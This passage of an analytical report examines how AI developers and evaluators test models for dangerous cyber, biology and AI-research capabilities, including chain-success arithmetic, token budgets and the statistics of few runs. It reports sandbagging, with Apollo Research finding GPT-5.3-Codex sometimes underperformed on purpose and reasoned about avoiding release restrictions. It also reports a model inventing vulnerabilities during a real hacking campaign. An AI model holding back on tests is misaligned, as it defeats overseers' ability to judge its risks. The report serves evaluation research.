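Part of the evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. On a subset of it, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21. METR had earlier scored the predecessor at 0.51 on the same subset. The apparent gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the predecessor was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic did not explain why.

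Google's case is clearer because Google corrected its result. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, based on a single attempt. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Meta used a set of cyber tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, but other researchers then raised the result on one of them from 5% to 100% with a better set-up. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's model was not dangerous but Meta's reasoning was still wrong.

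*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* goes further, suggesting that developers could train a version of a model to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, to learn how capable a determined attacker might make it. Only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through.

A model may also hold back on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on questions in subjects such as biology. It sometimes reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised the same worry when the newer models' scores fell slightly on some biology tests. He still doubted that the models were Critical in biology, and OpenAI had rated them only High. Anthropic looked for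 sandbagging in 1,000 of Opus 4.6's test transcripts and found no explicit cases, but acknowledged that it could have missed subtle ones.

### Which charges later results support

Righetti was right that the published tests did not support OpenAI's rule-out, but the rule-out itself may have been correct. OpenAI later rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and tested 19 scientists with doctorates for comparison. In February 2026, 17 months after o1-preview's release, every model in OpenAI's comparison still scored below the median expert's 42%. The multiple-choice version had apparently overstated o1-preview's skill.

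For o3, the gap between the evidence and the conclusion was closer to a real warning. In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of helping novices, and it treated the GPT-5 series, which began that August, as High in biology. Anthropic moved in the same direction more slowly. It said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had an ability similar to the one it later found in Claude Mythos 5.1, which it judged in September 2026 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

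Anthropic also defined its higher biology threshold more specifically. A model now reaches it if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. That addresses part of Mowshowitz's complaint, although Anthropic judged only "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short. On AI research, METR's outside tests of the same model were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low.

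Results on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, help to estimate how often a capable model fails an end-to-end test. GPT-5.2-Codex scored zero, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* attributed to limits in combining techniques without human guidance. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* then reported that the model completed some scenarios but still struggled with long ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had some successes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, about twice Sol's rate, and solved nine of ten scenarios at least once. The test was therefore hard but possible, and successive models made steady progress on it.

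OpenAI treated four of these models as High rather than Critical: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the four, only GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing. If all four really were High, one High model in four scored zero, which is close to the 30% in the worked example. At one in four, a score of zero would lower a 20% probability to about 6%.

Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, and OpenAI labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, without ever establishing that it was. If it was not, then none of the High models failed, and its score of zero was better evidence of inability than one would think from the label. But the three models that succeeded were later and more capable, and a model just above the threshold would probably fail more often than they did.

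## Whether skill at the parts adds up to the whole operation

Developers who treat strong component results as a warning assume that a model with the separate skills can combine them, or soon will, while those who find a failed operation reassuring assume that combining them is difficult in itself. Basic probability gives both assumptions some support. A model can be good at every step and still almost never finish the whole operation, but a small improvement may then be enough for it to finish most of the time.

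### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an operation has *n* steps that must all succeed. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the operation with probability

*P* = *p*^*n*.

The table applies this to a 32-step chain, the length of the UK AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones. The last column gives the approximate chain length that the model would complete half the time.

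| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Chain completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 97% | 38% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole operation rises by 69 percentage points. A tester who counts only completed operations would see almost no change as the per-step rate rose from 50% to 90%, and then a sudden jump, even if the underlying skill had improved steadily.

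Component tests may give little warning of a jump in success on the whole operation, because the gains that matter most come near the top of the scale. Raising the success rate from 97% to 99% adds less than one solved challenge on a test of 40, but if steps succeed independently, it raises the chance of completing all 32 steps from 38% to 72%.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how language models carry out long tasks. The length of chain that a model completes with probability *s* is

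*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

When errors are rare and *s* is 50%, *H* is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles *H*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same relation to explain why the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially. If the error rate falls by a constant proportion each year, the length grows by a constant proportion each year.

An older experiment, in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), comes close to this simple case. A small Google model operated a user interface, and a single wrong action failed the whole task. The model got 64–71% of individual steps right. It completed 21.3% of the five-step tasks and 7.6% of the six-step ones. The formula predicts 11–18% and 7–13%, which is roughly right but too low for the five-step tasks.

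### Repair, shared causes and untested skills

That experiment allowed no second chances. In a real network, a model can often see that something failed and try again. Suppose that it can retry a fraction *r* of its failed steps, once each. Its success rate per step then rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*rp*.

For a model that succeeds at 90% of steps on the first try, this makes a very large difference over 32 steps:

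| Share of failures it can retry | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% |
| Half | 94.5% | 16% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 40% |
| All | 99% | 72% |

Short tests measure only part of this ability. A model can rerun a failed command in any test, but only a long task requires it to go back several stages when an early assumption turns out to be wrong. Defences such as the lockout in OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario also reduce *r*.

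Repair also takes time. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Some of the extra steps probably went on tasks that were simply long, but a tester who stopped at 100 would have failed many runs that only needed more steps to succeed. Even if every run that reached the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, about 14% of tasks would still have failed for other reasons.

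The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated. A model might misunderstand the network in 5% of runs and get every step wrong in those runs, but make no mistakes in the other 95%. Its success rate would then be 95% both on each step and on the whole operation, instead of the 19% in the first table. Component tests can't distinguish this model from one whose errors are scattered at random, because each test is a separate run.

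Dependence between steps can also make the whole task harder than component tests suggest. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that models do not keep a constant accuracy per step over a long task. If a model has a 99% chance of success on each of the first 16 steps but only 90% on each of the next 16, perhaps because it has lost track of earlier results, it completes all 32 steps about 16% of the time. A component test that always starts fresh would measure 99% accuracy per step, which implies a completion rate of about 72%.

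Then there are skills that no component test covers, such as choosing a route or remembering which passwords work on which machines. If *q* is the probability that the model manages these, then

*P* = *q* × *p*^*n*.

With perfect component scores, *P* equals *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. No further gain on the component tests could then raise *P*.

Averages can hide a similar problem within the tested skills. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps of a 32-step chain but succeeds at the last one 5% of the time, its average success rate per step is 97%. A model with a 97% success rate at every step would have a 38% chance of finishing, but this model has a 5% chance. When steps are independent and errors can't be repaired, equal success rates give the best chance of finishing for a given average, so an average score gives only an upper limit on that chance.

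Irregular gives most weight to the hardest step when it rates an operation's difficulty. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the difficulty of a scenario is

*D* = *o*/5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1)),

where each *s* is the difficulty of one step, usually between 0 and 10, and *o* is a score for planning and orchestration, meaning the work of ordering and coordinating the steps. Two steps that both score 3.0 combine to 3.7, and a 3.0 with a 1.9 combines to only 3.2. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole operation 5.4. Planning accounts for 0.8 of that total.

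In this system, planning adds at most two points. But the scale measures difficulty for people, and Irregular's own results suggest that planning has been a much bigger obstacle for models.

### How a model can finish while failing many parts

A chain has one route, but a real network often has several. If there are *k* independent routes of *m* steps each, the model completes at least one with probability

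1 − (1 − *p*^*m*)^*k*.

If each route has ten steps and the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes a single route 35% of the time and at least one of three routes 72% of the time. If a tester gave the model all 30 steps separately, it would fail three on average, but it would still usually complete the operation.

The contrast is greater when a model's skills are uneven. Suppose a model can do all ten steps of one route but none of the other 20 steps tested. It scores 33% on the component tests, which looks reassuring, but it completes the whole operation whenever it finds that route. GPT-5.2-Codex did something like this when it solved OpenAI's Leaked Token scenario by a path that OpenAI had not intended.

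Alternative routes help less when they share a step. If all three routes start with the same step and the model manages it only half the time, the 72% falls to 39%. Switching routes also requires the model to recognise a dead end, and the failed attempt must not alert anyone who could close the other routes.

A developer who rules out danger because a model scores poorly on one component skill has to show that every practical route to harm requires that skill. OpenAI claimed, based on past attacks, that consistency is such a skill.

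### Component and scenario scores across six models

Irregular has run both kinds of test on successive OpenAI models. It calls its component tests atomic tasks.

According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company bases its scenarios on real incidents and works out what the attackers had to decide. It then draws an attack tree (a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires) and builds a new, private network around it. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or meeting recordings that contain a password.

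| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
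| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The models improved both in how many scenarios they solved and in how reliably they solved them. Unsolved scenarios add nothing to the average success rate, so if Irregular gave every scenario equal weight, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at the scenarios it solved at least once. The same calculation gives 41% for GPT-5.5, 44% for Sol and 66% for Astra.

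OpenAI reports that the cost per success on CyScenarioBench fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The success rate nearly tripled, which is enough to explain the saving even if the cost per attempt did not change.

The component scores predict some of this pattern. Suppose a typical scenario has six stages, two from each of Irregular's three domains, and the model succeeds at each stage as often as it does on the atomic tasks. Multiplying the scores gives these predictions:

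| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 10% | 11% | 10% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| Observed | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% | 28% | 59% |

The close fit for the middle three models is partly luck, since a different number of stages would have given a worse fit. The fit fails at both ends. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have almost the same component scores, but the first solved no scenarios and the second solved five. Small gains compound over a chain of steps, but not enough to explain this difference. Even over 32 steps, going from 86% to 88% would only double the chance of success, and GPT-5.4 scored lower on evasion than GPT-5.3-Codex.

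GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general-purpose counterpart of GPT-5.2-Codex, provides stronger evidence for the same point. It scored 100% on network attacks, 80% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 53% on evasion, according to figures OpenAI published with Irregular's results for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 scored lower in all three domains but solved five scenarios, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one.

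Astra was about twice as good at whole operations as its predecessor, Sol, which is much better than its component scores would predict. Irregular found that Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once, whereas Sol had solved all 22. Both challenges that Astra missed must have been in evasion, because it averaged 100% in the other two domains. A difference of two challenges could easily be chance, but there is no sign that better evasion explains the improvement in whole operations.

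Success on the atomic evasion tasks stayed close to 50% for all six models. If every scenario had contained one evasion step as hard as those tasks, with no retry and no way around it, Astra's expected success rate would have been at most 52%. It averaged 59%, which is only slightly higher, probably because many scenarios require less evasion than the atomic tasks or allow retries and other routes. Evasion could still be important in real attacks, where an alert defender may end the operation at the first mistake.

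### Irregular's explanation of the failures

Irregular attributes most of the early failures to untested skills rather than to weak techniques. It said that for GPT-5.2-Codex, "the observed failure mode is not missing individual techniques" but failing to order and adapt them reliably over a long task. GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way into the network but, according to Irregular, then failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or to change course when an earlier assumption proved false.

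Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models have trouble keeping thousands of actions directed at one goal, remembering the network's layout and what they have already tried, and abandoning a strategy that can't work. They usually write correct commands and suggest sensible next checks, but they don't build up the picture of the whole network they would need to judge which check matters.

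The same article has evidence that short chains became solvable before long ones, as the arithmetic would predict. Irregular's hard atomic tasks are small chains that can require a model to combine several vulnerabilities. Leading models scored near zero on these tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The models still failed every scenario at the end of the year, and began to solve some a few months later. Irregular credits the jump on the hard tasks to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolding, so compounding alone does not explain it.

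In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth on short tasks as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved no scenarios, and the other three models did better. GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early exploit and got no further.

Kimi K3 then became the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in Irregular's tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's report, attributes this to K3's ability to keep track of the attack, interpret tool output correctly and recover from failed approaches. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models is less about cybersecurity knowledge than about reliability and efficiency over long tasks.

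By July, the diagnosis was milder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol can chain steps within a scenario but gets worse when a task needs long, consistent reasoning or a quick decision. Irregular still considered it unreliable at carrying out many types of operation alone.

Irregular cites GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, as a real example of attackers supplying the planning that a model lacks. The attackers built software to coordinate a model's work on reconnaissance, exploits and stolen data, but they chose the targets, checked the results and made the main decisions themselves. The model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist. In the formula, the attackers' software raised *q* and their checking raised *r*, which let them use a model that could not have run the campaign by itself.

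### What the series cannot show

Irregular did not test all six models in the same way. It ran GPT-5.2-Codex through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex command-line program, and Sol in Irregular's own scaffold. Several models have two published scores on the same kind of test, which gives an idea of how much such changes matter:

| Model and test | First figure | Later figure |
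|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, network attack | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, network attack | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, vulnerability research and exploitation | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, evasion | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, scenarios | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, scenarios | 28% | 27% |

The atomic scores changed by up to 11 points for the same model. Some of that change may come from task selection, since OpenAI says Irregular first ran only its medium and hard tasks on GPT-5.2-Codex. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean very little, including the apparent decline in vulnerability research from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex.

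The two repeated scenario scores moved by only one or two points, so the rise from 11% to 59% is very unlikely to be due to the set-up. The earlier rise from zero is less certain, because Irregular has not published a second scenario result for either Codex model and warned that a different scaffold might get better results from GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also repeatedly gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it each time, so some of the change between February and March may have been greater persistence.

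Astra's result is still surprising with the later figures. Using the lower scores for Sol, the six-stage calculation predicts a rise from 17% to 27%, but the observed rate rose from 27% to 59%. Under the chain formula, the observed rise would require the error rate per step to fall by about 60%, regardless of the number of steps.

The published results also omit how many attempts each scenario received. Sol averaged 28% and never solved four of the 11 scenarios. If all the scenarios were equally hard for it and it had three attempts at each, it would miss about four by chance on average. With ten attempts at each, it would miss fewer than one on average, and the four would probably contain some obstacle that Sol could not get past. GPT-5.5, a model of similar strength, also solved seven scenarios. Sol solved one that GPT-5.5 had missed, so GPT-5.5 must have solved at least one of the four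 that Sol failed.

Irregular could separate the two explanations by publishing where runs stop. If Sol's failures came from small, independent errors spread evenly along a chain, about 53% of its runs would get past the halfway point of a scenario it completes 28% of the time. If Sol lacked a particular skill, its failed runs would cluster at the steps that require that skill. Irregular's new scoring system profiles each scenario step by step, which would make such a report possible, but the company has described its current measurements of how errors accumulate as coarse.

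The reason a model fails whole operations would affect how early a developer can predict that it will succeed. If small errors compound, a tester can measure the error rate and estimate when it will be low enough for a long operation, but a developer has no warning about a missing skill until someone tests for it directly. CyScenarioBench has an intermediate level for this purpose, in which the model follows a single branch of the attack tree. Scores on those branches would probably predict the next jump in capability better than average scores on the atomic tasks or the number of completed scenarios.

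## How far a failed run reflects the model or the test

The chain calculations treat a success rate as a property of the model. But testers decide how long a run can last, what software supports the model, where in the network it starts and how many attempts it gets. Any of these choices can lead to a recorded failure on a task the model might otherwise have completed. Two older ranges from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) help separate the effects of the model from those of the test setup, because AISI ran many models on them and published more than one result for some models.

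### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Folkerts and colleagues, from AISI and Irregular, described the ranges in a 2026 paper on multi-step cyber attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data from one range, The Last Ones, to study how results change with the number of tokens a model can use.

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. It starts without any passwords on a network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The model has standard hacking tools and gets feedback on whether it has completed the whole task, but not on partial progress.

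Cooling Tower, which has only seven steps, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), says the goal is to disrupt a power plant's control software.

AISI tested two versions, or checkpoints, of Claude Mythos Preview. These are the main results from spring 2026:

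| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (late April) | 2 of 10 | Not given | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not completed |

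The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved expert-level CTFs 73% of the time but finished the whole task in only three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, but the three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Those seven runs still got further than the simple chain formula predicts. If the model were equally likely to fail at every step and could not repair its mistakes, a 30% completion rate would mean failed runs stopped after about 12 steps on average. Stopping later suggests either a hard stage late in the attack or a budget that ran out, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

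### Runs that ended too early

A run ends when the model has used its token budget, even if it is still making progress. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute had stopped many of its earlier runs at 10 million. Only five of GPT-5.3-Codex's ten runs, five of Claude Opus 4.5's 15 and none of GPT-4o's ten continued past 10 million.

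The runs that stopped at 10 million tokens provide almost no evidence about whether a model could finish the task. If models above and below a capability threshold all fail at that budget, a failure does not change the 20% probability in the earlier examples. The short runs still measure how far a model gets within that budget.

AISI found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A minute of human work takes a model thousands of tokens and an hour takes millions, so a 20-hour attack should take tens of millions. More efficient models could need fewer tokens, but a tester who sets the same token budget for short and long tasks will cut off the long ones first.

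Different token limits can create an apparent gap between component and end-to-end results. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at an expert CTF. A model that then got 10 million for The Last Ones would have a fifth as many tokens for a much longer task.

Component tests can have the same problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on the six longest tasks in its set of short cyber tests, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its earlier failures on that task were clearly due to the test's token limit.

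### Rising and flat curves

When a model still fails at the largest budget, it is harder to tell whether the failure reflects the model or the test. The trend in the average score gives one clue. If the average is still rising when the tester stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues examined the last doubling of the token budget for The Last Ones, from 50 million to 100 million. They counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five models (GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) were still improving by this standard.

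The standard is easy to meet, however. With five runs of 32 steps each, one more step in a single run raises the average by 0.6 percentage points. If that gain comes from doubling the budget, it is equivalent to about two points per tenfold increase, which would count as continued improvement. "Still rising" may therefore mean only that one run took one more step, which is weak evidence that the model would eventually finish. A flat curve is stronger evidence, because it means that none of the five runs completed another step in the second half of the budget.

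The curves for the other two models were flat, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but below the maximum. The first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might have turned some of its failed runs into successes. It would probably have helped the newer checkpoint less.

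Even a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because software that manages the model's memory badly can also stop its progress. But it would be wrong to assume that a run failed because its token budget was too small. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling a typical budget of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the average score. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

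The size of the effect can matter for a developer's decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so 100 million tokens would take the model to about 35% if the pattern held.

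A low-budget score is still a fair measure of what a model can do for an attacker with little money. It misleads when a developer uses it to rule out what a well-funded attacker could do. Readers often can't tell which case applies. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on five tests outside cybersecurity, and 42 did not give a token limit.

### Software, persistence and refusals

AISI and Irregular tested whether a better set-up could turn failures into successes. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used forms of compaction to keep long runs going. Some models then solved tasks that no model had solved before. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

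These models were already able to solve the tasks when they failed them earlier. But AISI could not say precisely how much the design of the software contributed to the results and how much the models themselves did. Without compaction, a model may not be able to use the extra tokens well. Newer models also gained more than older ones from the same type of software, so part of the improvement depended on the model.

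A failure with mixed causes is difficult to attribute entirely to the model or to the test. For example, a model may be able to manage a very long task only if the software gives it a good summary of what it has done. For a capability threshold, what matters is whether an attacker could build that software. This kind of summarizing, called compaction, is simple enough that testers should usually assume an attacker could.

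A model can also fail because it gives up. On OpenAI's own range, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, including EDR Evasion and Leaked Token, which GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had failed. OpenAI attributed the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence at exploitation. If the earlier models had the necessary techniques but stopped too soon, an attacker could have restarted them, as Irregular did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But persistence often includes noticing why an attack failed and changing the attack, and restarting a model doesn't give it that skill.

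Refusals are easier to remove. A model that declines to attack a network will fail the range even if it is capable of doing so. OpenAI therefore gave AISI two versions of GPT-5.5 before release, the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. The company reported a single result for The Last Ones and did not say which version produced it.

### Why Cooling Tower did not test industrial control

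When Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before it reached the industrial systems, according to the AI Security Institute. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the IT part.

Let *a* be the probability that a model gets through the IT part and *b* the probability that it then completes the industrial part. The probability that it completes the range is *ab*, so when *a* is close to zero, the model almost always fails, whatever *b* is. The April result was therefore evidence about *a* but not about the industrial skills for which AISI named the range.

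The newer checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs. If *ab* is 30%, then *a* and *b* must each be at least 30%, so the model must be able to do both parts, at least on this network. The earlier checkpoint may have had the same industrial skills and lacked only a way through the IT part, but nobody can tell from its runs on this range.

A tester could measure *b* directly by starting some runs inside the industrial network, with the access the IT stage is meant to provide. This would turn part of the range into a component test. It would also be realistic, since an attacker might buy stolen credentials or get through the IT stage without the model's help.

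A report that a run failed can mislead if it doesn't say where the run stopped. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 says only that the model could not solve a range that simulates an industrial control system. A reader would reasonably conclude that the industrial part was too hard.

The safety document for Mythos Preview has a similar result. *Section 3*, a summary of the document's cyber section, lists an industrial range among the tests the model failed. It also reports that in outside partners' tests, the model completed a private range for the first time and carried out an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and called the results a lower bound because performance was still improving with more tokens.

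AISI was probably one of those partners, because its published verdicts on its own ranges use very similar terms. If so, Anthropic is largely reporting the same tests, and its results should not count as independent confirmation.

In another test in Anthropic's document, the model could not find new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. This failure is stronger evidence of a limit on its ability because the test targeted that skill directly, with no earlier stage to block the model. More tokens or attempts might still have changed the result.

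### What ten runs can exclude

A model can fail by chance even with a suitable budget and starting point. By the earlier formula, a tester who sees no success in ten runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. The table gives the corresponding limits for other results on The Last Ones. Each limit is the success rate at which a result at least that extreme would occur 5% of the time.

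| Completed runs | Example | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex, long runs only | 0% | 45% |
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 26% |
| 1 of 10 | GPT-5.5, OpenAI's report | 0.5% | 39% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5, AISI in April | 4% | 51% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 9% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 30% | 85% |

Of the two models that never finished, GPT-5.3-Codex has the wider range of plausible completion rates, because only five of its runs were long enough to count. A model that completed the attack 45% of the time would still fail all five runs about 5% of the time. The top of Opus 4.6's range also overlaps with the bottom of the range for the first Mythos checkpoint, so the completion counts alone don't prove that Mythos was better, although its higher average number of steps suggests it was.

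The improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints is less certain than it looks. If they were equally capable and nine of their 20 runs succeeded in total, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do can change meaningfully with later versions of one model. A capability ruled out in an early checkpoint may therefore be present in the version the developer releases.

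OpenAI and AISI reported three different success counts for GPT-5.5 within a few weeks. OpenAI reported one success in ten on 23 April. AISI reported two a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and three in its May report. Ars Technica also printed three at the end of April, but it gave Mythos Preview two, so it probably swapped the models' results.

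AISI attributed the new Mythos result to a newer checkpoint but did not explain why GPT-5.5's result changed. It may have rerun GPT-5.5, tested a different version, or corrected how it scored some runs. OpenAI's July comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol again used two successes for GPT-5.5, which makes a lasting improvement in GPT-5.5 less likely.

None of the explanations would change the conclusion much. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete one, two or three of ten runs 77% of the time, so the difference between two and three successes, which some commentators treat as meaningful, is mostly luck.

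Component scores also changed between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert tasks, down from the 73% AISI reported earlier in April. GPT-5.5's average was 66.7% in OpenAI's report and 71.4% in AISI's. The 66.7% figure had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the two models' scores were too close to rank.

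*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on attacks against web applications and company-style internal networks. The models completed a substantial share of the tasks, but their results varied widely from run to run. They also missed less obvious ways into a system and had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in. A single failed run on such a task could reflect either bad luck or one of these weaknesses.

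More runs would narrow the limits. A tester would need 59 runs without a success to exclude success rates above 5%, and even a 5% rate would give an attacker with 20 similar, independent targets a 64% chance of at least one success. The model costs would not be prohibitive. AISI's runs on shorter tasks cost about $10 on average, and at most $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $120 each, twice that maximum, 59 runs would cost about $7,000, although newer models may be more expensive and the tester would also have to pay to keep the simulated networks running.

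Extra runs guard only against bad luck, so a tester would do better to first extend a few runs, look at where they stop, and start some beyond the point where the model gets stuck. AISI has started looking for the smallest budget at which a failure is informative, by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve new tasks. It has also moved on to harder ranges such as Zero Energy, which two of OpenAI's models solved in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

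## Whether range results carry over to defended and real systems

A model that completes a range has carried out an operation, but only on a network that testers built for the purpose. A real network may be harder to attack because people are defending it, or easier because its owners were careless. In 2026, evaluators built several tests that help show how much these differences matter.

### What the early ranges left out

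AISI and OpenAI both warned that their early ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended network. On The Last Ones, no defenders responded and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The testers had also planted the weaknesses that made the attack possible.

Planted weaknesses guarantee that a range has a solution. If a model completes 60% of its runs on a range, but only one in four real networks has a comparable way through, the model would succeed on about 15% of real networks. Range results could also understate how often a model would succeed, because a neglected company network may have several ways in, while a range may have been built around only one.

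When a range doesn't penalise alerts, a model has no reason to avoid triggering them, so its runs don't show how quietly it could work if it had to. OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario did penalise alerts, which stopped GPT-5.3-Codex but not GPT-5.5.

*AgentCyberRange* criticises earlier public tests on similar grounds. Many of them start from a service that the model already knows to be vulnerable, or use small networks with a fixed attack path. Three newer tests each remove some of these simplifications:

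| Test | Target | Planted weaknesses | Automated defences | Anyone responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Simulated company network | Yes | Weak | No |
| Zero Energy | Simulated company network | No | Yes | No |
| FrontierCyber | Individual real products | No | Usually those of the product | Not reported |
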